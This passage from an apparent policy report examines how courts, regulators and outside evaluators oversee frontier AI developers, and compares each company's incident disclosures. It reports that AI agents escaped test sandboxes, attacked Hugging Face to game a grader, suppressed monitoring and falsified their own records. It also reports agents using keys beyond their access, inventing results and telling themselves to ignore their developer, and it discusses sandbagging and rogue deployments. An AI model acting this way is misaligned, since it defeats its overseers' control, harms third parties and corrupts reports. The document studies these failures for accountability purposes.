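Like the British government, California has a conflict of interest because it profits from companies it is supposed to keep in check. AI-related companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. This money helped turn a large budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which suggests that an elected attorney general can be fairly independent of the state's financial interests, at least after a well-publicised attack.

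### The FTC and the legislators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the American government's consumer-protection agency. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the agency's inquiry into the two companies became public on 30 September. On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena that agencies use to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit.

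Each FTC demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to an unnamed source quoted by Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The source said the FTC also planned to make top AI executives testify and to send demands to third-party AI organisations later.

The request for marketing materials makes sense because the FTC can act against business practices that are unfair or deceptive to consumers. Its lawyers will want to compare what the companies told customers about safety with the companies' own records. This is close to the verification of claims described at the start, except that the companies cannot choose which records to show. But the FTC has no general duty to check whether a model is safe, and it would be harder for it to act against a dangerous system that the developer never advertised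 or sold.

The FTC is also close to the White House. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, set up to oversee the government's response to advanced AI. He may therefore face the same political pressures that have made CAISI's leadership unstable, and a future president could lose interest in the inquiry.

Legislators can ask questions too. In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. A senator can make a company's answers public, which an agency often cannot do during an investigation. But a senator's letter is only a request, and a subpoena generally needs the support of a committee or its chair. Hawley's party will lose its Senate majority in January, so he will then need Democrats' help to compel answers.

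Australia, whose government websites feature in Bonta's complaint, has also held a parliamentary hearing. Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses within the country, but they have no practical way to force an executive in San Francisco to appear. A foreign company may still attend to protect its reputation or its government contracts. For a country without a large AI industry, those interests may provide more leverage than the formal power to summon.

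### Whether this scrutiny comes too late

Bonta sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face. An investigation can lead to compensation for victims and deter other companies from carelessness, but both would be of little help after a catastrophe.

The objection applies less to the AI Office, which can question developers before anything goes wrong. In its first requests, the office asked them how they secure, test and monitor their models. The order Bonta wants from the court would also apply to future tests. For most companies, though, American consumer-protection law is used only after a complaint or an accident.

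Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, has proposed mandatory government review of AI models. The June executive order lets developers decide whether to give the government early access. Mandatory review would remove that choice and allow officials to raise problems before a model reached the public.

A mandatory review just before release would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during a test. To prevent a similar attack, officials would have to inspect the test environment before the developer used it, and again whenever the developer changed it substantially. Unless Congress paid for many more specialists than CAISI has, these reviews would probably be either long delayed or superficial.

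### Whether the agencies know enough

Public authorities employ many more lawyers than AI researchers. The EU's AI Office has been trying to correct this. In July, the EU announced an expansion of the office, according to Fortune (2026), and the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, Mätzler reports. But the Scientific Panel first met in person only on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, so this expertise is still new.

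Bonta and the FTC have less technical support, but part of their work does not require it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests took place under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. A lawyer can compare such assurances with internal emails. Deciding whether the test environment was reasonably secure is much harder, and the state will need expert witnesses for that.

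A more serious problem is that the companies may not know the answers themselves. Virkkunen said they sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A fine can't make a company disclose information it doesn't have. If Larkfield never noticed its third incident, it could honestly tell the AI Office everything it knew and still give a wrong answer.

An authority could deal with this by demanding the raw records and having specialists search them, though the specialists might have too much to read, as the Hugging Face investigators did. Public authorities therefore need evaluators like METR, and compulsory powers would let those evaluators see records that a company would prefer to withhold. Article 92 already allows the AI Office to appoint outside experts.

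### Whether lawsuits discourage candour

A company that expects a lawsuit may write less down and tell outsiders less. Bonta's complaint gives other developers some reason to do so, because much of his evidence comes from OpenAI. Besides the count of more than 80 losses of control, he cites the company's report in early October that agents used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. He adds that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, presumably to show that it knew the risk.

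A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that the company should publish less of this research. The FTC's planned demands to third parties could have a similar effect. If the FTC sent them to evaluators such as METR, a company might hesitate to show an evaluator anything it would not want the FTC to read.

This drawback is real but easy to exaggerate. Companies had commercial reasons to keep quiet about incidents long before anyone sued them, and the AI Office reportedly found even their voluntary disclosures insufficient. OpenAI announced its four embedded assessments on the same day that Bonta sued, so it must have negotiated them before it saw the complaint. Its willingness to begin the next round in early 2027 will be better evidence of the suit's effect.

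Authorities can also encourage disclosure by punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself. The EU's separate fines for misleading answers partly do this. Bonta could similarly seek lighter penalties against companies that report incidents promptly and in full. If he instead sued whichever company had admitted the most, the others would have a reason to admit less.

To the extent that Bonta's first claim depends on misleading statements, a developer could protect itself by promising less about safety, much as Larkfield could pass a compliance audit by adopting a weak framework. The nuisance claim would make this tactic less useful, because Bonta could win it by proving that OpenAI's testing endangered the public, whatever the company had promised.

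## Can an auditor be independent of the company that admits it?

Public authorities can force a company to hand over its records, but many of the people who could interpret them work for evaluators that depend on the same companies' goodwill for access. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped giving METR access, METR would lose the kind of evidence that much of its recent work relies on.

Money is only one source of this dependence. If Larkfield admitted an evaluator that refused any fee, Larkfield could still reject the team member it found most troublesome, limit the work to one model, hand over the logs only three days before the launch, cut a paragraph from the report and discourage its engineers from talking. The evaluator could truthfully declare that it took no money from Larkfield and still never learn about the incident listed among the software bugs.

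### Who pays

METR is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also turns down donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include private foundations and UK AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. Transluce has also refused payment for its pilot at OpenAI.

Transluce and METR both still accept support from AI developers. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, and several developers let METR use their models for free. METR's *Featured Research* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among them. METR uses this free access for its general research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so a company that withdrew it would disrupt more than one project.

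METR's income has grown quickly. In October 2024, it announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists, its first funding on an institutional scale (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). CNBC (2026) reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and that in August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months. Contributions and commitments are not quite comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. METR needs the money largely for salaries. Elizabeth Barnes of METR has explained that it must compete on pay with the companies it assesses to hire people who might otherwise work for them. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

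Other evaluators do take money from the companies whose work they evaluate. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work, which includes testing Anthropic's safeguards and whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic justified this by citing the urgency of the work, and said that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. OpenAI also offers to pay its outside assessors.

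A consultancy as large as Accenture can survive losing one fee, but it may hope to sell the client other services. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. A small company with only two or three possible customers has to worry about survival. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

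Relying on donations also carries a risk, because METR's donors presumably worry about AI and an evaluator that depends on them might lean towards alarming conclusions. METR's recent work is somewhat reassuring, because METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to send the state's pollution control board a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and files the results.

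Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. Despite these seemingly strict rules, some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees.

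Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement with the board's help. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 they randomly chose about half of these for a reformed system that would last two years, and left the others under the old one. The reform had four parts:

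- **Assignment:** The researchers gave each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment:** A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to do the work properly and make a modest profit.
- **Checks:** Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to a random 20% of the measurement sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants again.
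- **Bonuses:** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare what auditors had reported with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports were often false. For particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, where the colleges found only 19%. A reading in that range shows compliance without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

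Auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to make such a false report. They still made some, placing 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, where the colleges' measurements placed 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants covered by the reform. The improvement therefore did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

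The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). The reductions were mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the board's habit of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, which had the most to fear from an honest report. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300.

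### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so they could not measure what each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The researchers doubted that higher pay would have done much without the checks, because auditors could have kept the extra money and reported as before.

METR refuses fees, and its donors do roughly what Gujarat's central fund did. But AI companies still decide whether to admit METR, and no independent body routinely repeats its measurements. The Gujarat experiment supports a combined change in who pays auditors, who chooses them and who checks their work. It is weaker support for changing only who pays, as METR has done.

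Repeating the measurements would be harder in AI. A second evaluator could rerun Larkfield's virology test if Larkfield had saved the model, but no test measures whether the overall risk of catastrophe is low. Two honest evaluators might disagree about that, so a bonus for accuracy would be hard to calculate.

The markets also differ greatly in size. In the first year, 42 audit firms audited the plants in Gujarat. Each audit took about three days of visits, while METR needed eleven weeks to study the pace of research at one company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business.

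There is also no evidence that AI evaluators invent results. Many auditors in Gujarat were selling a cheap formality, while METR and Transluce have reputations to protect and staff who care about the subject. The more useful warning from Gujarat is that certification, limits on repeat work and the threat of disqualification failed to keep auditors honest while the plants could choose and pay them. The FRONTIER Act relies on similar rules for verifiers, and each developer would choose its own.

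Duflo and colleagues cite a parallel from a rich country, a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### Who chooses the evaluators and their task

Anthropic and OpenAI both decide which auditors to invite. OpenAI can also screen members of Transluce's team for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but a company could use them as an excuse to exclude a researcher who had embarrassed it. Transluce has promised to report refused access, but its published terms don't commit it to reporting when OpenAI rejects a member of its team.

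An evaluator's staff can have conflicts of interest no matter who selects the evaluator. Many people with the right skills have worked at AI companies, and some hold shares they cannot yet sell. Others may want a job at the company they are assessing. Koivula and Tlaie treat both as threats to independence, and a ban on fees would not remove either. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it could not resolve, so readers can at least judge for themselves.

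A company has more influence when it sets the evaluator's task, because it can steer an honest evaluator towards a question with a favourable answer. METR, for example, wanted a broader first assignment at OpenAI than it got. If Larkfield knew that its monitoring was poor and its virology testing was good, it could invite evaluators to review only the virology tests, then publicise the result.

A broader project earlier in 2026 went better. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and confidential information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. METR published this conclusion even though all four companies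 had given it access and none of them can have welcomed the finding.

### How much evaluators can see

An evaluator who sees little has to rely on the company for the rest. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sorts evaluator access into three levels. These describe what a company provides, unlike the AI Assurance Levels discussed earlier, which describe how certain an auditor can be.

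At Access Level 1, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers. They can also read its written reasoning, use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, and turn its safety filters on or off. But they learn little about the company's own tests beyond short assurances. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

At Access Level 2, evaluators can also train the model further on material of their choice and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. They receive a detailed description of how the company ran its tests. At Access Level 3, they can examine and change the calculations inside the model, and read the company's full test reports and transcripts.

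Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the 22% that Larkfield's model scored on the virology test reflects its actual ability. With Level 1 access, she can rerun the test, but if the model scores 22% again, she may not be able to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is deliberately underperforming. With Level 2 access, she can train it on similar problems and see whether a hidden ability emerges. With Level 3 access, she can examine the model's internals for signs of deliberate underperformance and read the transcripts from Larkfield's own test.

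Deeper access also means evaluators could leak more. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design, and details of the safety filters would help an attacker get past them. The paper argues that companies can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. It described Level 2 as within every frontier developer's reach in January 2026. At that time, no outside evaluator had tried full Level 3 access on a model that its developer keeps private.

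Real arrangements can mix the levels. Transluce will mostly question OpenAI's models from the outside, as at Level 1, but will also read many transcripts from earlier training and test runs.

### How much time they get

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators have usually had much less time before launch. The periods below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model from developers' and evaluators' reports and then spot-checked.

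| Model and release | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI; three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing; access four weeks before release |
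| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Only GPT-5 came close to the European figure, and the three most recent releases were far from it. The list stops in April 2026 and may not be typical, because developers often don't disclose how long they gave evaluators.

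An evaluator with a short deadline may have to choose between a superficial report and none. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January, twelve days before the release, and a second two days later. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long and declined to give a formal assessment. This was honest, but it didn't delay the release.

If evaluators get more time, the developer's staff must support them for longer and the launch may slip. If the developer keeps changing the model during that time, the evaluators may end up testing something quite different from the final product. Embedded evaluators partly avoid this problem because they can start long before a launch and continue after it. But the company still sets the launch date, and evaluators who want to influence the launch decision have to finish before then.

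### Who edits the report

Developers differ in how much control they have over publication, as the terms at Anthropic and OpenAI show. METR's reports on Anthropic so far give no sign that the company used its editing rights to turn a bad verdict into a good one.

The more obvious harm is that outsiders cannot check the verdict. Anthropic, for example, removed most of METR's strongest evidence on the pace of Anthropic's research. If Larkfield removes the evidence that its monitoring failed, the evaluator can still write that the monitoring is poor, but Larkfield can dismiss this as unsupported opinion.

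Evaluators can limit the damage by explaining the conditions they worked under. Transluce will do this according to AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It will give its full findings to a board committee that is separate from the executives whose work it is assessing. That committee belongs to the foundation that oversees the company, so it is less independent than an outside authority would be.

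### The OpenAI dismissals

Documents rarely show everything that went wrong, so evaluators need employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers disagree about whether contact with outside evaluators was the reason.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

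Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied this, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers wrote in a joint letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang warned that the remaining staff would learn not to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

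OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In the same statement, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and to go ahead with outside assessments. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

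OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company may have good reasons to keep a personnel file private, and dismissed employees have an interest in presenting themselves as whistleblowers. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors, which counts against the most pessimistic reading.

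Whoever is right, an engineer who reads that OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact over his conversations with METR, and who cannot find out what he did wrong, will probably say less to the next evaluator. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator. Anthropic's rule that employees may talk to METR's staff as colleagues is much easier to follow than a case-by-case judgement.

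### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of that law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need only have reasonable cause to believe their report is true.

The protection depends on whom they tell. SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, to a manager with authority over the employee, and to certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. If a Larkfield engineer told her manager about a catastrophic danger and Larkfield dismissed her for it, she could sue. If she showed that her report contributed to the dismissal, Larkfield would have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. SB 53 does not list outside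 evaluators, so it would probably not help her if she had told only METR.

The danger also has to be severe. Most of what an evaluator wants to hear from staff is more ordinary, such as a test that was run with the wrong settings or a monitoring system that failed for a week. An employee who mentions these problems to an evaluator may reveal confidential information without meeting the legal standard for a whistleblower. SB 53 protects the developer's employees, so it probably would not cover an evaluator's staff if a company retaliated against them.

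Legislators could expand the list of protected recipients to include evaluators that a company has already admitted. This would add little risk of leaks, since these evaluators normally sign confidentiality agreements. Some companies might respond by admitting fewer evaluators, so the change would work best where the law also requires an outside audit.

### Remedies and what they would cost

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. Even $10 million is nearly three-quarters of the contributions METR received in 2024. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly because competitors that pool their money can face antitrust problems.

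A voluntary fund would still depend on its members. Larkfield could stop contributing after a bad report, and the fund's managers would know this when they chose the next evaluator. A compulsory levy would solve that problem but would need legislation. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund and provide its first money, which might give the companies too much say in its rules.

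Random assignment would stop a company from choosing a lenient evaluator. But with so few evaluators, a simple lottery might send specialists in deception to review a biology test. A body that knew the field could pick at random from the two or three organisations qualified for each task and keep the chosen one in place for several years. Developers would then have to open their systems to people they had not chosen, so each organisation would need security clearance in advance.

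Banning auditors' staff from owning shares, and requiring a cooling-off period before they join a company they have assessed, would address their conflicts of interest. Both rules would make recruitment harder for organisations that already compete with AI companies for talent. A researcher who had to wait two years before returning to industry would reasonably expect higher pay, which donors or the common fund would have to provide. Koivula and Tlaie also favour replacing a company's evaluators after a set period. That would prevent evaluators from growing too close to the company, but each new team would spend its first months learning what the previous team knew.

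Some of these rules would need a public body to enforce them. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CNBC. The state could record auditors' conflicts of interest there, though a registry cannot force a developer to hire a listed auditor.

The least burdensome remedy is to give evaluators the right to report when a company refuses their requests. Transluce and METR already have versions of this right, and it places almost no burden on a company unless the company has refused something important. However, an evaluator who wants to be invited back may avoid requests that the company is likely to reject, which would leave no refusal to report. Koivula and Tlaie would add a protected channel for reporting interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

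Reporting a company's refusal to share information is most useful when someone else can act on it. If an evaluator disclosed that Larkfield had withheld its list of software bugs, the AI Office would know which document to demand.

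## What companies disclosed about incidents in 2026, and when

An authority can demand a document only if it has reason to think the document exists. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems during a test, the victim may not notice, and the developer may hold the only record. OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed accounts of such break-ins in 2026, which gives some support to the view that developers will report incidents adequately without being forced to. To test that view, we need four dates for each incident: when it happened, when the developer discovered it, when the developer told the affected party, and when the public found out.

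### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran the test on computers that should have had no open connection to the internet, and it switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet starting on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an internal research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

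Hugging Face's security team was the first to notice the intrusion, and stopped it after about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face announced the incident on 16 July.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged odd activity on its internal network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its own response, so the companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. Willison (2026) describes this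 overlap in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July in a preliminary statement. OpenAI (2026) mentioned an unnamed "pre-release model" in that statement. In an update a week later, it said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI gave a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published its 37-page technical report on 26 August.

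### The warnings OpenAI missed

The August report described several warning signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of internal software. They took the software offline, changed some settings and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July. The managers in charge of incident response had not understood that the agents were cooperating. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

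How quickly OpenAI disclosed incidents therefore depends greatly on the starting date used. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack one day after connecting the attack to its own models, but it described the earlier incidents in training at the Black Hat talk, about ten weeks after the sighting in May.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood staff

The three outside researchers who studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request published a 91-page report on the same day as OpenAI's own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI restricted the dates the researchers could examine. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later.

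The investigators made their three visits, six days in all, between 29 July and 16 August. For the first two, they had about 285 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators complained that the material was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

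METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents believed that the program marking their work would check how they had reached each answer, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that program worked. This finding corrected OpenAI's statement of 21 July, which had described an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that worried the agents, and a much simpler form of cheating would have worked.

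Agents had also learned to falsify parts of their own records. The investigators found this in roughly 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale.

To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good practical answer to the completeness problem that Brundage and colleagues describe, at least for one incident, but it cannot reveal incidents that the company has not mentioned.

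Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. AI agents did most of the reading for the investigators, and these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that a plainly malicious act was malicious. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of the model, so the investigators depended on the company for both the evidence and the model that read it.

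The investigation's scope was also narrow. The investigators could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, the extent of the security breach, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour, and they could not run the internal model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators said it had made no important cuts beyond those they noted.

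METR also admitted that, while drafting the report, its staff worried that harsh findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would not have had that worry.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's next major disclosure went much worse. In June, one of its internal agents got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, while researching spending on medicines, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the Australian government described the portal's contents as non-sensitive.

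Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws its timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of past training and test runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

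Services Australia did not see the email until the following afternoon. It confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on 19 September. Albanese announced the breach at the United Nations on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". This might explain a delay in telling the public, but it is a poor reason for not telling the portal's owner. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach, although the government was responsible for five of those days. Anyone else could have found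 the same weakness during that time.

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of bad behaviour by its models, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that OpenAI puts incidents affecting a third party on what it calls its "Slow Track", but intends to publish an initial notice as soon as it can.

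Companies can have good reasons to delay announcing an incident, since an early announcement may help attackers before the victim has fixed the problem. On 18 September, the Australian agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. But a victim can only make that request once it knows about the incident.

OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), posted on 28 September. Albanese said that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that OpenAI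 would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025.

### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic's disclosure in July is much better evidence for the voluntary approach. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic began searching the records of its security tests for similar behaviour and stopped all its cyber tests. It searched 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

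Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident only to April. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In all four runs, it recognised that the company was real, but this did not make it stop. In another case, harmful code that Claude Mythos 5 had posted online ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model caused the third breach but stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

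Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed its breach. If Anthropic had not disclosed the breaches, the public might never have learned about them.

Readers still have to rely on Anthropic's interpretation. The company considers the incidents closer to an operational mistake than an alignment failure, and is somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped. Three cases are too few to show a trend, as Anthropic acknowledges. The company was discussing a review with METR that would include all the transcripts, and was still planning one about a month later.

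### How long each disclosure took

The table also includes two of the six cases OpenAI published on 16 September, with dates from Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. In one, an internal model found access keys online and used them without permission, then made up the figures it had failed to obtain. In the other, an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself without being prompted, including one to ignore messages from its developer.

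| Incident | Event | Discovery by developer | Notice to affected party | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days from first break-in to discovery; notice the same day; OpenAI's statement 1 day later |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September by the prime minister; 28 September by OpenAI | Up to 54 days to discovery; at least 29 more to notice; 96 from event to first publication |
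| Three breaches (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with two of three reached | 30 July by Anthropic | 85 to 114 days to discovery for the earliest; 3 more to notice; 3 more to publication |
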